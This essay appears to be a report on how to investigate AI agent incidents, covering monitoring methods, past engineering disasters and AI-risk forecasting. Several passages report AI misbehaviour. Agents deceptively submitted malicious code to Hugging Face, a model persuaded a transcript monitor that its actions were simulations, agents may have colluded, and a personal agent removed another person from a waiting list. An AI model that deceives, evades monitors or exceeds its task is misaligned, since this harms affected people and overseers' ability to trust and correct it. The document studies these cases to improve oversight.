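Medical researchers had a similar problem during COVID-19, when doctors needed answers before a conventional systematic review could be finished. In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question, and two people usually screen each one independently. A rapid review shortens or drops some of these steps. In a living review, researchers revise the conclusions as new studies come in.

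The living review is a good model for an incident summary. The July accounts of the Hugging Face attack got the start date and the motive wrong, and a dated summary that listed its changes would have made it easy to see which claims still held. Recording what a search excluded, and why, is just as useful in an incident summary.

The accuracy figures do not carry over so easily. Researchers test language models as screeners by comparing their choices with those of human reviewers, but relevant studies are usually far more common in a literature search than serious incidents are in a developer's logs. The same illustrative model would perform very differently in the two settings:

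| | Incident logs | Literature search |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant records per million | 20 | 10,000 |
| Relevant records found | 19 | 9,500 |
| False flags | about 1,000 | about 990 |
| Share of flags that are relevant | 1.9% | 91% |

A missed record may also matter more. Leaving out one small trial of forty will often barely change the average result, but a missed transcript may be the only record of a break-in. A study's abstract is short and written to summarise the study's findings, while an agent's transcript is very long and may contain entries the agent falsified.

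### When the tool may share the fault

The strongest objection to the August investigation is that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, and some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators could not rule out that Sol "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". They also worried that reading so many messages from cooperating agents might make Sol more inclined to side with those agents. They noticed no specific lies but were not confident that they would have. Critics replied that the method would fail if models really were scheming together, which is the situation people fear most.

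A milder fault was that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, but this made the account worse. The second agent answered that the first may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it.

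Anthropic measured a similar effect in its own monitoring. It gave the records of its incidents to a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8, which reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated written claims that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

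Removing the reasoning can make a monitor miss incidents. In the incident involving Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor flagged the model's written admission of harm but none of the actions or results, so it would probably have missed the incident without the reasoning. An investigator should run the search with and without the reasoning and have people read the transcripts on which the two versions disagree.

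One proposed remedy is to use models from different developers, which are less likely to share a quirk of training or to favour the model under investigation. Comparing their results also gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose one model finds 15 true cases and another finds 12, with 10 in common. The second model found two-thirds of the first one's cases. If it also found two-thirds of all cases, there are about 18. Together the models found 17, so they missed about one. This estimate assumes that their mistakes are independent, and it will be too low if both accept a plausible excuse in the same transcripts. A developer may also refuse to send raw reasoning to a competitor, though it could run a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

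Planted test cases are better for measuring how much the tool misses. If investigators hide 100 known examples among the records and the tool finds 95, its true catch rate for examples like those is probably between 89% and 98%. This doesn't measure how well the tool catches kinds of misbehaviour they didn't plant. A deceptive model might also recognise the planted cases and report those faithfully.

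Human spot checks are good at catching general sloppiness but can easily miss a single well-chosen lie. If 5% of the claims in a summary are wrong, checking 50 at random has a 92% chance of exposing at least one. If only one claim among 500 is false, checking 50 has a 10% chance of finding it. People should therefore check every claim that would change the decision, and sample the rest. METR's experience suggests that checking claims is slow, because an excerpt from a message board or a chain of thought may make little sense without the many pages around it.

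None of these remedies is enough against a capable model that is trying to deceive, but they expose ordinary errors, which are the ones investigators have documented. Evidence from outside the model also helps. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

Some of the August findings depend on Sol more than others. The scale of the communication is fairly safe, since anyone with access to the message board can recount the messages. The finding that no agent carried out a serious, well-hidden deception of humans is much weaker, because it assumes Sol would have noticed and reported one. For negative findings like this, a second search with an unrelated model would be worth the expense.

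### Evidence from public reports

Outsiders can also gather evidence that no developer has selected. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that laboratory tests may show behaviour that never occurs in real use, and they look for incidents in what people publish about their own AI systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, now does this continuously through its Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government.

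Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice the June figure, bringing the total for 2026 to over 1,600. The Observatory counts any case with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour, so the incidents vary widely. In one case, an Australian's personal agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular morning class to give its user the place.

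The Observatory relies on posts on X, mostly by software developers, so it counts only behaviour that somebody noticed, recognised as important and posted about. It therefore thinks its totals are too low. Some posts could also be exaggerated or leave out what the user had asked for. The jump in July is hard to interpret because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack that month, and people who had read about it may have been more likely to post. More people may also have been using agents. Without knowing how many agents were running, we can't turn these counts into a rate of misbehaviour.

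Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* and ranked user-reported transcripts among the three most promising ways to detect a loss of control from outside. Shaffer Shane advised on the paper, so its endorsement of his method is not fully independent. They also qualify it, concluding that public sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Companies hold many of the most useful records, such as internal logs. The Observatory wants those companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

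A smaller collection can give more detail about each case. METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, scores each of its 44 incidents on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what it did to conceal this. Twenty-five involve both overreach and concealment, and in five the agent took active steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely.

Public reports are probably most useful as leads. If several people independently describe the same odd behaviour in the same model, the developer can search its logs to find out how often that behaviour happens.

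## Why warnings are explained away, and how to guard against it

People who have good evidence of a danger can still conclude that nothing needs to change. Inquiries after a disaster often find that someone had described the danger beforehand and that colleagues had a reason for not acting on it. Such reasons tend to arise in these ways:

- People take a good outcome as proof that the system is safe.
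- A deviation that did no harm last time starts to look normal, and then so does a slightly larger one.
- Engineers repair the part that failed and assume that they have dealt with the cause.
- Several organisations share responsibility, and each thinks that another is handling the problem.
- Whoever would pay for bad news looks for a harmless account and stops looking once there is one. Anthropic's first explanation of its 2026 incidents, which it revised two months later, may be an example.

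### Experiments on near misses

The effect of a good outcome is the easiest to study by experiment. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss that avoided failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and the manager who failed significantly lower, so a manager who gets lucky has little reason to investigate what nearly went wrong.

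Dillon and Tinsley then studied how near misses affect people's own choices, partly by having them operate a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. In one experiment, everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also got a paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, people with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

Feeling reassured after surviving a risk can be reasonable, because survival is some evidence that the risk is low, but one success is very weak evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a machine fails on 13% of its runs or on 2%. After one run without a failure, the probability that 13% is the right figure falls only from 50% to 47%. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that their participants probably weren't making this kind of calculation. The participants felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had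 become less likely.

The way a near miss is described can change its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern held for households deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, for Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and for an oil rig threatened by a storm, and among people with different levels of expertise. The study covered only disasters avoided by chance, so its findings may not apply when someone's last-minute effort prevents one.

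When a mudslide misses a house because of where some trees happen to stand, the owner may decide that the house is well protected or that it was nearly destroyed. Dillon's *Close encounters* suggests that near misses mainly affect how bad people imagine the consequences to be, and affect their estimate of the odds less. If so, giving the owner a more accurate probability may not change what he does.

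Most of these studies come from one small group of collaborators, and a simulated rover is very different from a real launch. But because the researchers decided who would hear about a near miss, the studies avoid the bias of choosing cases by their outcomes.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas leaked through. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that the rings sometimes came back eroded. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Thiokol did not accept what early tests implied about the joint, and NASA played the problem down in management briefings as it grew worse.

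Managers justified continuing with what looked like an engineering argument. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to about a third of the depth at which rings failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected that the design did not allow for any erosion. The erosion therefore meant that something was wrong, and managers were mistaken to treat the remaining rubber as a margin of safety.

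The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her account: people gradually redefined anomalies as normal, in a culture of production pressure, deference to hierarchy and rule-following. Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch decision argues that managers followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives. They put each case of damage through the official review, found a reason to accept it, and then judged the next flight against the damage they had already accepted. NASA later did the same with foam that struck the shuttle during launch, until one piece caused the loss of Columbia in 2003.

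The night before Challenger's launch, very cold weather was forecast, and Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA officials answered that O-rings had been damaged in warm weather too. The engineers could not prove that cold had caused the damage, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

The point about warm weather seemed strong because of the flights people were comparing. A University of Waterloo statistics handout uses that night's three-hour teleconference to illustrate the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. The participants looked at flights with damaged rings. There were seven of these, and four had taken off at 61°F or above, so temperature appeared to make little difference. The undamaged flights belong in the comparison as well. Extracts from an official report in the Los Angeles Times (1986)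 give these figures for the 24 earlier flights:

| Air temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights with no reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 61°F | 3 | 0 |
| 61°F or above | 4 | 17 |

If temperature had no effect, the chance of the three coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would be (7 × 6 × 5) / (24 × 23 × 22), or about 1.7%. The Rogers Commission later printed the chart both with and without the undamaged flights.

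The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989, with data from 23 flights before the accident. They used logistic regression to model how the odds of damage changed with temperature, then estimated how likely the damage was to destroy the shuttle. They concluded that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced this to about 2%. The 13% is an extrapolation, because no earlier shuttle flight had launched at a temperature close to 31°F.

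A launch with a 13% risk of disaster still has an 87% chance of avoiding it. If Challenger had returned safely, managers could have cited a successful launch in freezing weather against the engineers the following winter. The 24 earlier successes were also weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had carried a 2% risk of destruction, the chance of losing none of them would have been 0.98²⁴, or about 62%.

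People still disagree about how much this was a failure of communication. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers were still opposed, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known everything. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, criticizes later writers for mostly adding analysis to confirm this account. If Vaughan is right, informing more people might not have helped, because they would have applied the same accepted limits. Her account fits the earlier flights better than the night before the launch, when the engineers who knew the joint best did not regard launching in such cold as normal.

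### Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut off the water supply to a steam generator at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor's cooling system began to overheat, and a relief valve opened to release the pressure. According to an event report held by the NRC, the valve received nine open and close signals in 40 seconds and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape.

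NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* reports that within six minutes the remaining water was hot enough to boil, yet the gauge operators used to judge how much water they had went to its maximum. Thinking the system was too full, they shut off the pumps injecting emergency water. About 25 minutes passed before an operator realised that the valve was open and stopped the leak by closing another one. The core was unharmed, but the reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power and had little heat to remove.

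Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, suggested in a memo that November that the company tell its other customers when to leave the pumps running. Frank Walters, who worked in the department responsible for operator training, replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out all right. In *A Little Background*, Devanney describes the reply as sarcastic. Devanney is openly critical of the company, but the exchange is well documented. The index to a hearing of the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island, in the NRC's records, lists Walters's letter as an exhibit.

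Bert Dunn, the company's head of emergency cooling analysis, tried again. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) called the matter a serious concern and wrote that operators had to keep the pumps at full flow until the injected water could fully offset the reactor's heat. More memos followed, but the company sent its customers no new instructions. On 28 March 1979, thirteen months after Dunn's memo, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators cut back the emergency water, and about half of the core melted. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, describes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* how closely the start of that event resembled the later accident.

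Walters made the same mistake as the people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment, but he had some reason to be reassured, because an operator had found the open valve. He missed how much the outcome depended on the low power level. A local repair could not have fixed the problem. The first corrective action in the NRC's record concerns the control system that sent the false signal, but Kelly and Dunn worried that operators at other plants would misread the same gauge.

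Responsibility was also badly divided. A utility ran the plant, the NRC regulated it, and Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, advised on procedures. Even within Babcock & Wilcox, the engineers who understood the danger worked in a different department from the people who could change the training. LSE (2010), a collection of essays on close calls, describes how information can end up in the wrong place. Its example is that undertakers may notice an unusual pattern of deaths before any government department does.

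### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The city had a military microbiology facility. If the anthrax had come from there, the Soviet Union was probably violating the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. When the United States raised the matter in 1980, Soviet officials said the victims had caught it from infected meat.

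This was false, but there were good reasons to believe it. Anthrax occurred naturally among livestock in the region, and people can catch it by eating infected animals. Soviet doctors could point to damage in the victims' intestines. New cases appeared over about six weeks, while many experts expected people who inhaled the spores on a single day to fall ill within days. The accusation came from a Cold War rival with its own reasons for making it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on biological weapons, heard Soviet doctors present their evidence in 1988 and judged their account plausible.

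The medical clues had likelihood ratios close to 1, so they did little to separate the two explanations. Inhaled anthrax can spread through the blood and damage the intestines, and spores can remain in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness. Better evidence existed. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but local pathologists had quietly kept tissue samples and notes. In 1993 they were able to publish their findings, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

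By then President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson led a team to the city, and in a 1994 paper in *Science* they mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip running from the military site to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979.

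Meselson was wrong in 1988 partly because the people with the strongest motive to conceal the cause also controlled the records. For thirteen years, Soviet officials needed only a plausible story about infected meat, because nobody could collect the evidence against it.

### The hindsight objection

People who study a disaster know how events turned out, but people at the time did not. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of this problem. The United States was reading Japan's coded diplomatic messages before the attack of December 1941. In one sent that September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in each part of Pearl Harbor. In hindsight, the message looks like preparation for a bombing raid. But Japan was also collecting information about ships in Manila, Panama and other ports, and many other signs pointed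 to an attack on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter concluded that the analysts had plenty of true signals but could not pick them out of the noise of irrelevant and misleading ones.

The objection also applies to Challenger. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could have destroyed it, and investigators wrote the history of the one that failed. If a different part had failed, they might have found memos warning about that one. Dalal and his colleagues used only data from before the accident, but they knew from the accident which part to analyse.

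The same is true of Sverdlovsk, since Meselson's scepticism served him well in another case from the same period. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a toxin, "yellow rain", over parts of South-East Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen in the droppings of wild honeybees, and most scientists now accept this explanation. Someone who always believed the more alarming account would have been right about Sverdlovsk and probably wrong about yellow rain.

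The objection that a warning looks clear only in hindsight is weaker when someone described the specific danger in writing beforehand. More than a year before Three Mile Island, Dunn identified the mistake that operators would make and the instruction that would prevent it. The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers named the O-rings and a minimum temperature. Both warnings could be understood before the accident, and both came from people whose job was to understand that part of the system. Even Pearl Harbor had such a warning. In March 1941, the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii named a surprise air attack launched from carriers as the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu, the island where the base lies. They could not say when one might come, and the signals of late 1941 did not make that clear either.

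But an organisation still has to decide how strong a warning must be before it acts. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* treats this as setting a threshold, which depends partly on the consequences of false alarms.

### Testing four remedies on the cases

One safeguard is to write down predictions before the facts are in. This suits Sverdlovsk best. If infected meat was the cause, the victims should have been linked by the shops where they bought it or the households where they ate it, whereas after an airborne release they should have been along a line downwind. Outsiders could not check this in 1980, but they could have recorded in advance how they would interpret a refusal to let anyone investigate.

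Challenger was lost despite written standards, because managers accepted erosion that the design did not allow for. A prediction should therefore come with a stated consequence, such as grounding the shuttle until someone explains the damage. Someone outside the programme should have to approve any change to the prediction or its consequence.

Another proposal is to appoint someone to argue for the alarming reading. Thiokol's engineers and Dunn were already doing this and lost, but they had no right to an answer from anyone with the authority to act. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference and that none sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown. An advocate with direct access to that team might have stopped the launch, if the commission was right about how the team would have reacted. At Babcock & Wilcox, a deadline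 for a written reply might have been enough. However, colleagues will soon stop listening to an advocate who objects to everything.

Counting every near miss and every uneventful run would have helped most with Challenger. The calculation takes a few minutes with a complete list of flights. However, it only helps if decision-makers take statistics seriously, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes a former head of reliability at NASA as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". The NRC's precursor programme began too late to help with Davis-Besse, though its catalogue now includes the event. A count would have helped little at Sverdlovsk, where the dispute was about the cause of a single outbreak.

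For Challenger and Davis-Besse, the strongest of the four safeguards is to place the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Thiokol's engineers later testified that they had felt pressure to prove the launch unsafe, when they were used to having to prove a launch safe. Nobody could have shown that the joint would seal at 31°F. Babcock & Wilcox would have had to show that operators could safely turn off the pumps, which would have been much harder than sending its customers a letter. Other governments had no way to impose this burden on the Soviet Union.

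Proof of safety can't mean certainty, because then no flight could ever be approved. The Thiokol engineers' rule is a good model, because it only required NASA to stay within temperatures at which the shuttle had already flown. The rule was still imperfect, since the O-rings had been damaged on the 53°F flight too.

Some evidence also suggests that organisations can get better at recognising near misses. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, studied whether what an organisation tells its staff can help. Research by Peter Madsen and colleagues, reported in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of its projects. Madsen adds that managers have to back up what they say, because employees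 quickly work out what their managers really value. The historical pattern at NASA is only a correlation and, as Kelly and Dunn found, recognising a near miss doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

### The reception of Bing's Sydney

When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, under the persona known as Sydney, the company blamed very long conversations and limited their length. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* says that Mikhail Parakhin, who was in charge of Bing, treated the behaviour like an easily patched bug. Sydney soon became a joke, and people set its outbursts to music. Gwern sees this as the normalisation of deviance. Each strange conversation did no harm, so people found the next less alarming and more entertaining.

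He also thinks the patches left the underlying problem in place. By 2024, users were reporting similar personas in other companies' models. The most striking came from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to behave like an assistant. Gwern thinks these personas appeared because the published conversations had entered the text companies use to train new models. If so, Microsoft's limit could not have prevented them. But some of these users had asked for Sydney by name, and imitating a famous character on request is little evidence of how a model would otherwise behave.

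The harmless reading was therefore partly reasonable, because Sydney could not carry out its threats. But Microsoft could have tested its explanation by writing down how often it expected threats in short conversations and then counting them. The public couldn't do this because it saw mainly the conversations that had gone wrong, much as the people on the teleconference had looked only at the damaged flights, but Microsoft also had records of the ordinary conversations. If the burden of proof had been on Microsoft, it would have kept the strict limit until it could explain the threats, but it began to relax the limit within days.

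## Forecasting what an incident will lead to

When Microsoft relaxed the limit on Bing's conversations, it was betting that the threats would not return in a worse form. Anyone who decides how to respond to an incident makes a similar bet, and writing down the prediction behind it as a probability lets others check it later. For each response under consideration, a decision-maker needs to estimate how likely the incident is to recur and how likely something much worse is to happen.

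A response that lowers the chance of a repeat doesn't always lower the chance of a disaster. Closing an accidental internet connection might prevent most repeats of the Hugging Face attack but do little about a model that looks for other ways out. A response could even make repeats rarer but a disaster more likely, if it taught a model to hide the misbehaviour that people had been noticing. Precursor analysis estimates how close a past event came to disaster, but it doesn't predict which of these effects a developer's next step will have.

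### Writing a question that can be scored

"Will the agents go rogue again?" is a poor forecasting question because people could argue about the answer forever. A usable question fixes the event, the threshold, the date and the source, for example:

- Event: an agent run by the developer enters another organisation's computer system without permission, and nobody instructed it to.
- Threshold: the agent reads or changes data that is not public.
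- Date: the agent gets in between 1 January and 30 June 2027.
- Source: the developer, the affected organisation or a government agency confirms the event in writing by 31 December 2027.

The source has a later deadline because incidents often come to light slowly. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident only in August, so a question that closed at the end of June would have wrongly resolved as "no". Even with the extra months, forecasters are predicting only disclosed incidents, so a secretive developer will look safer than an open one.

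Defining the threshold usually takes the most work. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked about disasters that AI might cause by 2030. They counted AI as the cause only if more than 80% of a panel of researchers thought the disaster would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. Partway through the study, they added that drone attacks in Ukraine would not count, that an attack with a far deadlier bioweapon made possible by AI would, and that a fall in a company's market value would not count as damage.

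Another of their questions was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study does not make clear how hard avoiding shutdown was meant to be. A system might pass by keeping spare copies running, or it might have to get into secured computing clusters, which is much harder. Two forecasters who agree completely about what AI will be able to do could therefore give very different probabilities.

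A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. One score means very little, and forecasters earn a reputation only over many questions.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

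A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened. It is easy to mistake for a claim that the assumed event would cause the other. For example, strict US government rules on AI may reduce the danger, but their passage may also be a sign that AI has become alarming enough for politicians to act. A forecaster could therefore expect more danger in a world with the rules and still support them. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants took into account everything the assumed event would reveal about the world, so they say their results can't show whether participants thought a particular event would itself raise or lower the risk.

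In an illustrative case, forecasters estimate after an incident that the chance of a serious repeat within six months is 10% if nothing changes and 4% if the developer installs a fix. Someone choosing a response can conclude that the fix removes 6 percentage points of risk, or 60% of the total, only if the two forecasts describe worlds that are identical apart from the fix.

Suppose they don't, and the fix is useless. The forecasters are unsure whether this developer is careful, in which case the chance of a repeat is 4% with or without the fix, or careless, in which case it is 12%. They expect only a careful developer to install the fix, so their forecast for a world with the fix is 4%. If they hear that the developer has not installed it, they think there is still a 25% chance that it is careful:

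0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 12% = 10%

The forecasts are again 10% and 4%, and both are sensible, but installing the fix would remove no risk. The opposite error is also possible. If a developer installs a fix only when its engineers discover that the fault is worse than they thought, repeats may be more common after fixes than without them, even though every fix reduced the risk.

One remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss will decide whether the developer installs the fix, because a coin toss reveals nothing about the developer or the fault. Forecasters also need to know whatever the decision-maker knows, or they will treat the decision as a clue to what they haven't been told. Where possible, it is better for the developer to run a real experiment by resampling the model from the recorded situation and applying the fix to a random half of the runs. Forecasters still have to estimate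 how often such situations will arise.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known study of how much a warning would change people's forecasts. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 22 participants disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

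Eleven of the participants were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were concerned about AI. They were mostly safety researchers and generalists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

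The forecasts hardly moved. The median went from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the study.

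The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts, nearly all of them by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. These are the median answers to the questions closest to a warning shot:

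| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics | Chance of the event: concerned | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens: sceptics | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes one disaster with over 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion in damage | 3% | 17% | 0.25% | 32% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage (ten-minute forecast) | 0.2% | 9% | 0.32% | 37% |
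| The same two disasters (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off (one-hour forecast) | 1% | 25% | 1.0% | 25% |

The sceptics' figure was 0.25% for a single disaster with a threshold of 10,000 deaths. For a series of escalating disasters, it was 0.32% after ten minutes' thought and 1.3% after an hour's. A version of this result has circulated that mixes up the two questions, with the sceptics going only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of disasters that killed 100,000 people or cost more than $10 billion. Either deaths or financial cost is enough to meet the thresholds, so a computer failure that cost $10 billion and killed nobody could meet the first one.

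Resolving the question about evaluators would do the most to bring the two sides together, but it would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Most of this would come from the concerned side becoming less worried if nobody had found these abilities by 2030. Of the questions that would be settled by then, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants would be greatly reassured if several well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic's forecast would not change.

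### Whether the sceptics were stubborn

Arithmetic requires some of the small updates that look like obstinacy. A person's present forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If they expect their forecast to rise on average, they have reason to raise it now. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of it ever rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

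This limits how often sceptics can expect large updates, but not how large an update a very surprising event should produce. A forecast can rise to at most the original probability divided by the probability of the event. For the single disaster, that ceiling is 0.1% / 3%, or about 3.3%. For the escalating disasters, which sceptics considered much less likely, it is 0.1% / 0.25%, or 40%. Sceptics raised their forecast to only 1.3% in that case, although any figure up to the ceiling would have been consistent with their other estimates.

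Their reason becomes clearer if we turn the numbers round. Bayes' theorem gives the chance of the escalating disasters by 2030 in a world where AI does cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

0.25% × 1.3% / 0.1% ≈ 3%

Someone with these forecasts believes that even a world heading for catastrophe would probably see no such disasters before 2030, though the medians may come from different people and are only a rough guide to what any one sceptic thought. This belief is sensible for someone who expects the dangerous period to come late in the century. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant. Sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be very hard and that society would react to early disasters.

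The small update is therefore reasonable if AI develops slowly, and hard to defend if it develops fast. The sceptics' forecasts of AI progress have so far proved too slow. The institute recruited them from its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved.

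These misses do not show that the forecasters were wrong about extinction. Benchmark results in the same few years tend to rise together, so several misses may reflect a single mistake about the speed of progress, and a forecaster who made that mistake can still be right that killing everyone is hard. But the expectation of slower progress was the best justification for updating so little after a disaster, so a sceptic who accepts that AI is moving faster than expected should now react more strongly to one than the 2023 figures suggest.

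The sceptics were also more worried than the 0.1% figure suggests. Their median forecast was a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, compared with 40% in the other group. One participant thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

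Extinction by 2100 is the wrong thing to forecast when handling an incident. A sceptic could read about the Hugging Face attack and conclude that another attack within six months was quite likely, without changing their estimate of extinction risk. The two groups would probably agree more easily about the next six months, and could soon find out who was right.

### How well AI systems forecast

An incident may call for dozens of forecasts within days, which makes AI forecasters appealing. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which AI bots compete with each other and with a team of professional human forecasters. The questions cover science, technology, health, geopolitics and AI, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*.

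In the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, and professional forecasters narrowly beat them. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of eleven analyses, confirms that the professionals have won every such comparison so far. But *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* expects the best AI systems to match the best humans in about six months, and reports that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

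Metaculus also enters its own bots in its Cup, a public competition, and their results look very different depending on the comparison:

| Metaculus Cup | Best placing given for a Metaculus bot | Among people who forecast on over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026 the bot finished in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of those who took part seriously. The first figure overstates its skill because many entrants answer only a few questions. Specialised bots can do better, and one from the company Mantic came eighth in a 2025 Cup.

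Even these tournaments are too short to rank the top bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the ten best bots average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, where a score measures how far a bot outperformed the other entrants. The confidence intervals on these scores averaged about 8.5 points wide, more than the 5.7-point gap between first and tenth place.

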